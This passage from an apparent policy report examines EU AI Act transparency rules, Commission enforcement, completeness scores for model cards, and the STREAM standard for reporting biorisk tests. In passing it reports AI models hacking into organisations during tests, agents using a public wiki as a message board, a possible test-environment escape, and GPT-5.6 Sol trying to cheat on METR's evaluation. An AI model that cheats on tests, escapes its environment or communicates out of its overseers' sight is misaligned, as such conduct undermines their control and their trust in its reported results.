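For each relevant test, the Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples show what sort of questions the testers asked, but they are too few to check a score. If human raters would dispute 8% of the scores, as in Vishwarupe and colleagues' invented case, someone who read five random answers would have a 66% chance of seeing none of the disputed ones. With 50 answers, the chance would fall to about 1.5%. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample and would usually need one. The developer draws the samples, so the AI Office can't confirm that they are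 random without access to the complete set.

Under the Code, tests should be reproducible, meaning that the same data, code, techniques and conditions give consistent results, so that other researchers can validate or improve on them. Samwald and colleagues give several ways for a developer to show this. For example, an independent group could repeat the test successfully, or the developer could securely give the AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation. In the second case, a test could count as reproducible even if nobody outside the company had repeated it.

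The rules on outside evaluators are stricter than California's. A developer that used none must show that it met one of the conditions for an exception. A developer that did use them must explain why it chose them, and either describe the access and resources they had or arrange for the evaluators to give the AI Office that description themselves. If the evaluators provide it, the developer can't overstate how much time they had for testing.

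Measure 7.4 also requires the developer to include any available reports by these evaluators and by outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings.

After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only variant. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This access may be more useful to the public than the Model Report, because evaluators can publish what they find. But the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the requirement doesn't apply to models that count as no riskier than an earlier one.

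### What reaches the public

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The Code doesn't explain when publication is necessary, and the developer makes the first decision. A developer could argue that publication is never necessary, because the AI Office already has the full report. An outside scientist could reply that it is nearly always necessary, because independent experts often notice mistakes that a small team of officials would miss. The scientist's argument seems better.

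If the developer publishes a summary, it can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. It doesn't have to include the parts that would help an outsider most, which are the conditions that would overturn the developer's justification and the test samples.

A developer doesn't need to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer model". To qualify, the new model must score no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. The developer must also have no reason to expect new kinds of danger or a material increase in risk. The reference model must either have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. In the second case, the developer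 must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A model from before the Code may never have had a Model Report, so there may be no public summary for either model.

In the table, the last four rows apply to developers that have signed the safety chapter and whose models pose systemic risk.

| Information | Public | Companies that build on the model | AI Office |
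|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended tasks and acceptable uses | If the developer publishes them | Yes | On request |
| How the developer trained and tested the model | If the developer publishes it | What they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations | On request |
| Reasons for accepting the risk | High-level results, where publication is "necessary" | Same as the public | Yes |
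| Conditions that would overturn those reasons | If the developer publishes them | Same as the public | Yes |
| Test methods and random samples | If the developer publishes them | Same as the public | Yes |
| Outside evaluators' reports | If the evaluators publish them | Same as the public | Yes, as far as confidentiality allows |

There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. Publishing weapons tests in detail would be dangerous, and companies would probably resist handing over unredacted reports if their rivals could read them. The EU gets a more complete document by limiting who can see it. These reasons don't apply to everything in a Model Report, however. The first two conditions for Heron 2 reveal no dangerous details, and the developer could publish them without giving away how its safeguards work.

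It can be hard to tell which summaries developers have published, because the Code doesn't prescribe a title or format. A system card could serve as the summary if it describes the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, as the main cards from Anthropic and OpenAI do. Google DeepMind's separate safety report on Gemini 3 Pro might also qualify. Without a label, a reader can't know whether the developer considers a document to be the Model Report summary or has decided that no summary is necessary. The simplest way to find out is to ask the developer which document it is relying on.

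### What the Commission can do with the evidence

For the first year, the Commission could not force developers to comply, and companies could choose whether to let it test their models. In May 2026, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had promised to secure access to Anthropic's Mythos model, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August.

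That changed on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the new powers by article:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it test a model, or have someone else test it, and demand the access this requires.
- Article 93 lets it order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
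- Article 101 lets it fine a developer.

Before giving an order under Article 93, the Commission usually holds talks with the developer. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, that is €300 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information, so a developer takes a considerable risk if it tells the AI Office something its own records contradict. The rule on false answers does not cover statements in a public card.

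It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough people to use these powers well. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* counted 40 people working on AI safety. These officials may have to read unredacted reports from several companies, request larger samples and repeat some of the tests.

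A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, and the European Commission has set up a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. Companies that build on a model have a separate channel for reporting its developer. If they suspect the developer of withholding required documentation, they can complain to the AI Office, which has the power to demand it.

### First use of the powers

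The Commission first used the powers in late August 2026, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), it asked selected developers of advanced models how they protect the models from theft and monitor their use after release, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they respond to the evaluators' recommendations. It sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies.

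The questions about evaluators are useful because a card that mentions "outside experts" often leaves out the details they ask for. But the Commission did not name the developers it had asked about security. It said it had not asked some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but Regnier would not say when. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. Without the date of the report, nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can tell whether the company reported promptly, or whether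 it was treating the episode as a serious incident.

A few days later, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Developers' claims about cyber abilities need this kind of outside check, but readers will benefit only if the agency publishes some of its results.

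### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that Claude models had hacked into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. EU officials quoted by Euronext said both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before they became public.

In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called the inquiry the first test of the rules. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission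 spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company.

The Commission may not have the authority to act on these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them, because it exempts research and both companies were running tests. One exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That fits the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released.

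Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code partly supports this reading because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so the companies may have a strong defence if the exemption applies.

If the Commission goes ahead, it should start with better evidence than California's Attorney General had. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, so the AI Office should already hold unredacted Model Reports for any of the models involved that they sell in the EU. It could check whether either company had listed an escape from a test environment among the conditions that would overturn its justification, and whether it updated its report afterwards. The public can't check this unless the companies or the Commission release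 the relevant pages.

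## Measuring how complete a card is

The public can't read the Model Reports that developers send to the AI Office, so they have to judge a developer's claims from its public card. Completeness is the easiest thing to measure about a card. It is the share of expected items that the card contains, whether or not they are true or testable. Researchers have measured it for tens of thousands of cards, first with keyword searches and more recently with language models. The scores help readers find gaps, but two scores for the same model can be more than 60 points apart, and a card can score 100% without containing a safety claim that anyone could refute.

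### How to build a completeness score

Anyone who builds a completeness score has to decide which items to expect, when an item counts as present, how many points each item is worth, and where to look for evidence. The evidence might come from the card alone, everything the developer has published, or the developer's answers to a questionnaire.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, made these choices with safety in mind. They based their list on Annex IV of the EU AI Act and a Stanford University transparency index, and divided it into eight sections. They say the list has 23 items, but their table shows 36. Of the 100 points a card can earn, 25 are for its safety evaluation (including jailbreaks and deception) and 20 are for critical risks (including help with weapons and cyberattacks).

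The table applies their weights to two invented cards.

| Section | Points | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | 15 | Full | Empty |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | Full | Full |
| Model data | 15 | Full | Empty |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | Full | Empty |
| Intended use | 10 | Full | Empty |
| Critical risk | 20 | Empty | Full |
| Safety evaluation | 25 | Empty | Full |
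| Risk mitigations | 4 | Full | Full |
| **Total** | **100** | **55** | **55** |

Card A is complete except for its safety evaluation and critical risk sections, which are empty, so it scores 100 − 25 − 20 = 55. It would score 75% (six of eight) if all sections counted equally, or 61% (22 of 36) if all items did.

Mamirov and colleagues chose uneven weights so that a card without safety information could not get a respectable score. But the total doesn't show what is missing. Card B also scores 55, with full sections on tests and risks but almost nothing on what the model is, how the developer built it or what it is for. For readers who care about safety, the section scores are therefore a better place to start than the total.

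The rule for deciding whether an item is present can affect a card's score as much as the weights do. Mamirov and colleagues describe a rule in which a program searches the web for documentation of each item, three language models label what it finds as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. The project's *AI Transparency Atlas* dashboard describes a simpler rule. An item earns full points if the information is present and none if it is absent, so one vague sentence about jailbreaks earns the same 4 points as a 20-page account of them.

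The published totals are consistent with all-or-nothing scoring, since each is a multiple of the 4 points an item is worth. The 50 models that Mamirov and colleagues scored lost the most points on deception (148 in total), hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up (124), and child safety (116). If scoring was all or nothing, the program found no documentation of deception tests for 37 models, of hallucinations for 31 and of child safety for 29.

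A program can also miss information because developers use different headings for it. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documentation of five frontier models and 100 models on Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A program that looked only for the heading "Intended use" would wrongly mark many cards as incomplete.

The choice of evidence can lower a score in the same way. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked 635 benchmarks for 28 items of documentation and found a median completeness of 10.7%, or three items. But much of the documentation came from an existing collection that covered only 211 of the benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, documentation was 93% complete for those in the collection and 11% complete for the rest. The low median may therefore show mainly that most benchmarks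 were not in the collection, and their creators could have documented some of them well elsewhere.

### What Hugging Face cards left out

The largest study of completeness is now mostly of historical interest. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. The study used keywords to decide whether a card had each section. For example, a mention of CO2 counted as a section on environmental impact.

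| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they trained a model and left out how well it worked and where it failed. Even a section that counted as filled might contain little. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in the evaluation sections by topic and found performance results in 26.9% of those sections. If that automated sorting is right, only about 4% of all cards reported any results. Most of these results were averages over a whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had proposed model cards largely to get results for separate groups of people.

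Developers can fill in a section of a card without giving it much thought. Of the 639 cards with an environmental impact section, 542 used standard text from a model-building tool that generates part of the card automatically. The fill rate for that section therefore mostly measures how many people used the tool, though the tool's emissions figures may be useful.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. A member of the team who worked at Hugging Face wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next week. It then compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the uploads with those of 92 similar models whose cards it had not changed.

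In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the first batch, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as the comparison models' 2.4%. Liang and colleagues' suggestion that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch is unconvincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and downloads of the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. The only clear effect comes from 16 models, so the experiment is weak evidence that cards increase downloads. It also didn't test whether users understood the models better.

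*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the site's 500 most downloaded open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had some information specifically about safety, but only 106 had a policy on acceptable uses.

Chae and colleagues measured the depth of documentation by counting keywords related to safety and governance. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the differences in depth. The developer mattered more. Documentation for Meta's and Google's models tended to contain more of these keywords than documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models. So users can't assume that a model with millions of downloads has thorough safety documentation.

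This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier study, in which the 100 most downloaded models had cards averaging 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. Liang and colleagues compared popular models with tens of thousands of obscure ones, while Chae and colleagues compared popular models with each other. The two studies also measured different things. A keyword count is a crude measure of depth, because a card that mentions "bias" ten times scores higher than one with a single careful table of error rates.

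The gaps that researchers find also depend on which requirements they check for. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten Hugging Face cards with 43 ethical requirements, drawn mainly from AI ethics guidelines. All ten cards covered the quality of the data, the training or the results, but few covered security, privacy or audits. The sample was small, and earlier studies had praised half of the cards, so typical cards may well do worse.

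Cards from the leading developers are much longer. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 of them, puts the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words, nearly 150 times the Hugging Face average in 2022. Cards this long mention most topics, so a keyword search would hardly distinguish between them. A stricter rule for counting a topic as present is more informative.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

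The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses a stricter rule and scores companies instead of cards. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities assess each company's flagship model on 100 indicators, each worth one point. They consider whatever the company has made public, including answers it writes for the Index. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

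The fall in 2025 led to headlines such as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, although that article mentions that the criteria had changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. It also made several indicators stricter. For example, companies could previously earn a point for a vague description of what their model could do, but in 2025 they had to list the abilities they had specifically trained it for in the later stages of development.

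The nine unchanged indicators can account for at most 9 of the 17 points by which the average fell, and only if every company earned all nine in 2024 and lost them all in 2025. At least 8 points must therefore come from indicators that the team changed or replaced. Companies may have become less open on those subjects, or the questions may have become harder. To tell which, the team would have to score the 2024 disclosures on the 2025 indicators.

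The set of companies changed too. The Index scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time in 2025, and they averaged 21.5. The nine companies it scored in both years averaged 49 in 2025. That is 9 points below the 2024 average, compared with a 17-point drop when the new companies are included. However, the 2024 average also includes companies that later dropped out.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report for the Index also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, partly because they use them to publish new information. In 2024 they disclosed new facts on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which explains much of that year's rise in scores.

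Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and that of Mistral, a French company, by 37. Stricter questions alone probably don't explain such large falls, since Amazon lost only 2 points and IBM rose to 95, the highest score in the Index's history. Still, the averages don't show that companies withdrew nearly a third of what they used to publish.

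### Why xAI scores 75.5 on one scale and 14 on another

Mamirov and colleagues rank xAI among the most transparent developers, with an average of about 80%, but xAI shares last place with Midjourney on the 2025 Index. Both teams scored Grok 3, so differences in the models they scored don't fully explain the gap. The Atlas totals below come from applying the published weights to the section scores on the project's dashboard.

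| Model | Atlas | 2025 Index |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 75.5 | 14 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 77.5 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 68 | 41 |

The Atlas scores Grok 3 higher than Gemini 2.5, while the Index gives Gemini nearly three times Grok's score. Grok 3's Atlas score would still be 75.5 if all eight sections counted equally, so the weights don't explain why it is high.

Part of the gap comes from differences in what the Index and the Atlas cover. The Index has 34 indicators on the resources that went into a model, such as the sources of its training data and the pay of the people who wrote some of it, and xAI scored on at most 3 of them. Another 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. The Atlas doesn't cover most of these subjects, and a company could keep its data suppliers secret while still being open about safety.

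But xAI also did badly on the subjects that both lists cover. The Index has five indicators on risk and five on safeguards built into the model, and Grok 3 met none of them. The Atlas gives the same model 100% for critical risk.

Much of this is probably explained by the rule for counting an item as "present". To earn all five risk points on the Index, a company must list the risks it considered, publish its test results when it releases the model, release the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests, and name its outside evaluators. On the Atlas dashboard, a company earns the points for cyber risk if the program finds information about cyber risk.

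The Index and the Atlas also use different scorers. Two members of the Index team scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They discussed the rest, then gave each company a chance to object. The Atlas relies on a web search and the votes of language models. Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent as an assistant and found that it often turned up facts they had missed, but it also returned irrelevant material that took an expert to recognize. The Atlas program may make the same mistake, without an expert to correct it.

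Timing may have helped xAI. The Index team gathered its evidence on Grok 3 in May and June 2025. By the time the Atlas came out in December, xAI had published cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, and a search for Grok 3's risks could have returned text about those later models.

The Index is the better guide to whether outsiders could check xAI's claims about Grok 3, because its criteria cover whether a developer publishes results and the means to repeat them. In a third ranking, the policy group ARI scored seven models on 21 metrics and also put an xAI model last, giving Grok-2 19.4 out of 100. ARI gave its highest score, 88.9, to Meta's Llama 3.2, whose successor got only 31 on the Index. Rankings that agree about xAI can therefore disagree widely about another company.

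### A complete card with nothing to refute

Suppose the developer of Heron 2, the invented model from earlier sections, wants a perfect score. It writes something for all 36 Atlas items, including these:

| Item | Points | Entry in the card | What a checker would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | 5 | "We assessed these risks with outside experts and found them acceptable." | The tests, and the result that would have been unacceptable |
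| Cyber risk | 5 | "Heron 2 gives attackers only limited help." | The meaning of "limited" |
| Jailbreaks | 4 | "Heron 2 resists a wide range of known jailbreaks." | Which jailbreaks, and how often they fail |
| Hallucinations | 4 | "Heron 2 may sometimes give inaccurate information." | How often, and on which questions |
| Deception | 4 | "Our tests found no evidence of concerning deception." | The tests, and what counts as concerning |
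| Red-team results | 1 | "Our red team's findings helped us improve our safeguards." | The findings |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the card scores 100. It contains some facts anyone can check, such as the release date, but no safety claim with a stated observation that would refute it. The entry on hallucinations is the hardest to refute, because even a thousand correct answers wouldn't contradict the word "may". Chae and colleagues found many real sentences of this kind, such as warnings that a model "may generate harmful content". They call them "non-operational safety claims" because the developer doesn't specify how it tested the model or which failures it saw.

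A rule that rewards detail would lower Heron's score, but the developer could raise it again without making the claims checkable. It could write that 12 specialists spent three weeks asking the model 1,400 questions about biological weapons, and that the answers scored 31% against a pass mark of 40%. That entry would be much better, and a false figure in it could get the developer into legal trouble in California. But if the developer keeps the questions and marking rules secret, even from outside bodies, nobody else can repeat the test.

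A nearly empty card can also contain a checkable claim. Suppose Heron's card contained only the earlier promise that a named version refuses at least 90% of the prompts in a public test. Outsiders could check that claim, but the card would score about 7 out of 100 on the Atlas, with 1 point for refusals, perhaps 4 for handling disallowed content and 2 for naming the version.

Reuel and colleagues measured completeness and reproducibility separately and found a real case of the same mismatch. MMLU-Pro, a widely used set of exam-style questions, has 26 of the 28 documentation items they looked for. Yet 98% of the 5,079 published results on it lack at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Across all benchmarks, the figure is 96.5%. Without the settings, an outsider who gets a different score can't tell whether the original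 was wrong. Three organisations tested GPT-5 on the same mathematics problems and published scores from 84.7% to 98.9%.

### Completeness as a first step

Completeness still matters because nobody can check a claim the developer hasn't made, or repeat a test on a model version it hasn't named. If a card has no results on jailbreaks, a reader can ask the developer for them. People also agree more easily on whether a card includes a test, such as one of biological knowledge, than on whether the test was good enough.

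This argument supports only some of the items. To test a claim about jailbreaks, a checker needs the model version, the prompts and the scoring rules, but doesn't need to know how much water the data centre used. The Index includes indicators for both kinds of information. Three of them come close to measuring checkability, because they measure whether a company has published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards.

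Companies earn few of these points. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies. Twelve published results from tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough for others to repeat the tests. Four tested for risks before release and reported the results on release, and only IBM let outsiders repeat those tests. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked, but none made it reproducible. A reader who wants to know whether a company's claims can be checked would learn more from the three reproducibility indicators than from its total score.

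Even an outsider who can repeat a test may not know which result the developer would accept as refuting its claim. The Index has a separate indicator for whether companies disclose the level of risk they would consider too high, and seven of the 13 did. The Index gives no credit for confidential access, so a developer that showed its prompts to a government institute but not to the public would score nothing for reproducibility, even though the institute might be able to check its claim.

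Reuel and colleagues warn that completeness scores can be used for "safetywashing", making a product or company look safer than the evidence justifies. A developer could present a high score as proof that it tested its model well, but completeness "measures only documentation adequacy, not the rigor of the underlying evaluation". Heron's developer could truthfully advertise a transparency score of 100%, and many customers would take that to mean the model was safe. Reuel and colleagues' own system therefore reports what is missing from published test results without giving grades or pass marks, though they admit that they can't fully prevent the misreading.

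The Atlas is more prone to this problem because it publishes percentages and labels scores of 80% or more "excellent coverage", including Grok 3's 100% for critical risk. The label is accurate if "coverage" means only that the program found something on each subject, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a judgement about the risk itself.

Mamirov and colleagues recognise that developers might write cards to raise their scores. They reply that their method requires specific detail, that three language models are harder to fool than one, and that comparisons with other companies and over time would expose anyone who inflated a score. But the requirement for specific detail doesn't match the rule on their dashboard. Using three models helps only if they make different mistakes, and all three read the same search results. Comparisons would expose padding if only one company did it,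 but not if the whole industry learned to write one careful sentence per item.

When a developer cites a completeness score, readers should find out who chose the items and what counted as covering them, then read the passages credited for the safety items. More specialised checklists make this easier. STREAM, for example, covers only reports of dangerous-capability tests, so its questions are much closer to what someone checking a safety claim needs to know.

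## Judging how a dangerous-capability test is reported

Suppose the card for Heron 2, the invented model from earlier sections, states that the model scored 31% on a test of biological weapons knowledge. The developer gives 40% as its threshold for concern, so it concludes that Heron 2 can't give a novice meaningful help. A reader can't tell from this whether the score supports the conclusion. The questions may have covered the wrong skills, the testers may have made little effort, or the developer may have chosen 40% after seeing the 31%.

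*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard published by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues in August 2025, lists what a card should include about a dangerous-capability test so that outsiders can judge it. They wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It doesn't fully cover red-teaming or studies of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help.

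### What a reader needs to know about the test

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the card should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would settle the question, and an example question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
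| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and how the testers tried to draw out its full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The developer's conclusion, what would have changed it, and any disagreement about it |

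Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so a single test rarely has to meet all 28.

A card has to describe the threat because a test can measure the wrong thing. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a small group of novices with about $15,000, whose main obstacle is specialised laboratory work. For that threat, testing whether a model can troubleshoot failed experiments is more informative than testing whether it knows textbook facts.

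Readers need to know a test's format and scoring rule to interpret its result. If Heron's test was multiple choice with four options, guessing would score about 25%, and 31% would be poor. If the model had to write out laboratory procedures, 31% could be alarming. Scoring was harder when METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, measured the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, because the model tried to cheat. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, the result was 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, 71 hours if METR excluded the affected data, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A card that gave only one of them, without the scoring rule, would mislead its readers.

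A low score may also reflect how the testers ran the model. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and that evaluators don't always report the setting (NTI, 2026). Safeguards can lower a score too. If Heron refused half the questions and the graders marked every refusal as wrong, it would have answered 62% of the other questions correctly. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers tests for which OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous biology questions. SecureBio found the model highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks.

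An average score can hide a model's best results. In one of STREAM's sample entries, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. The best run may matter more when a test measures a dangerous ability, because an attacker may need only one good answer.

The card should also give human scores for comparison and state how much time the participants had, which tools they could use and what they earned for doing well. Experts who rush through a test score lower than they otherwise would, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

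The last category is about how the developer used the results to make its decision. The developer must explain which tests it relied on most, whether anyone disagreed about the risk, and how long its staff had to consider the results before release. It must also state what evidence would have "falsified" its conclusion. This criterion covers much of what makes a claim checkable, but a card could meet it even if only the developer could obtain that evidence.

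A card earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Information in another document doesn't count. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies. But STREAM measures only the reporting, so a badly designed test could get full marks if the card described it thoroughly. As with general completeness scores, a high mark doesn't mean the model is safe.

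### Three cards from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had co-written STREAM, published a comparison of three developers' cards with the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examined OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and the June version of Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these cards partly because they were unusually detailed, so typical cards of the time were probably worse. All three cards came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have written them to meet it.

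For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the card independently. All three then discussed the scores and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Only one researcher did the first scoring of the Gemini card. The companies' safety teams could object before the scores became final.

At least one card partly met 16 of 23 criteria for at least one test, and eight of those 16 were fully met somewhere. No card met the other seven. (The total is 23 instead of 28 presumably because some of the alternatives never applied.) These figures combine the best parts of all three cards, and the entries for single tests did worse:

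- In the o3 card, the entry for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. The entry for a set of long-form questions about biological risk met 8 of 22.
- No entry in the Claude Opus 4 card met more than 11 of 23.
- No entry in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card met more than 5 of 19.

None of the three cards gave an example question, fully described the elicitation, or stated concrete conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusion about dangerous abilities.

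Other gaps were easier to fill. For example, the Gemini card compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors the model, but the results overall are still much more worrying than the original chart.

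The Claude Opus 4 card reported on a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. The card gave no example question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning a procedure. With so few questions, the score was also imprecise. If a model answered 20 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 44% to 75%.

Reed and colleagues had the "overall impression" that cards were becoming more detailed, but did not score any later ones. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a newer grading against STREAM, so it isn't clear how much the reporting has improved. NTI complained about missing reasoning settings in August 2026, which suggests that the gaps in how elicitation is reported have not closed.

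### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

To rule out a capability, a developer needs to show that the model fails a test easier than the dangerous task. Someone who can't follow a cake recipe can't run a restaurant kitchen, so failing the easier task is strong evidence that the model can't do the dangerous one. Passing is only weak evidence that it can, because many people who can bake a cake couldn't run a kitchen. Showing that a model has the capability requires a high score on a test at least as hard as the real task.

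In a sample entry from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, because science undergraduates score 60%. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer would have to test further. Heron's 31% could rule out the danger only if the test was easier than the real task and the testers had drawn out the model's full ability.

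This method stops working when models get too good at the easy tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had rapidly become saturated, meaning models score close to the maximum. Models mostly scored below the human experts on these tests in early 2023 but later clearly overtook them. The strongest models no longer get the low scores that would still be reassuring.

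An easy test can also hide progress. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and an earlier model, o1, using a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires a model to select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not published its recommendation when OpenAI wrote the card, but a reader of the card would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

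A developer that can no longer rule out a dangerous capability can build a harder test, or assume the model has the capability and add safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that developers increasingly rely on safeguards, and that there is no agreed way to judge whether they are effective. When a developer relies on safeguards, the claim to examine in its card is that they will stop people from using the dangerous capability, rather than that the model lacks it.

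### Thresholds chosen after the result

If Heron had scored 43%, its developer might have found reasons to raise the threshold from 40% to 50%, such as the questions being easier than expected or human experts doing better than expected. Either reason might be true, but a reader who saw only the final threshold couldn't tell whether the developer had raised it to correct a mistake or to excuse the score.

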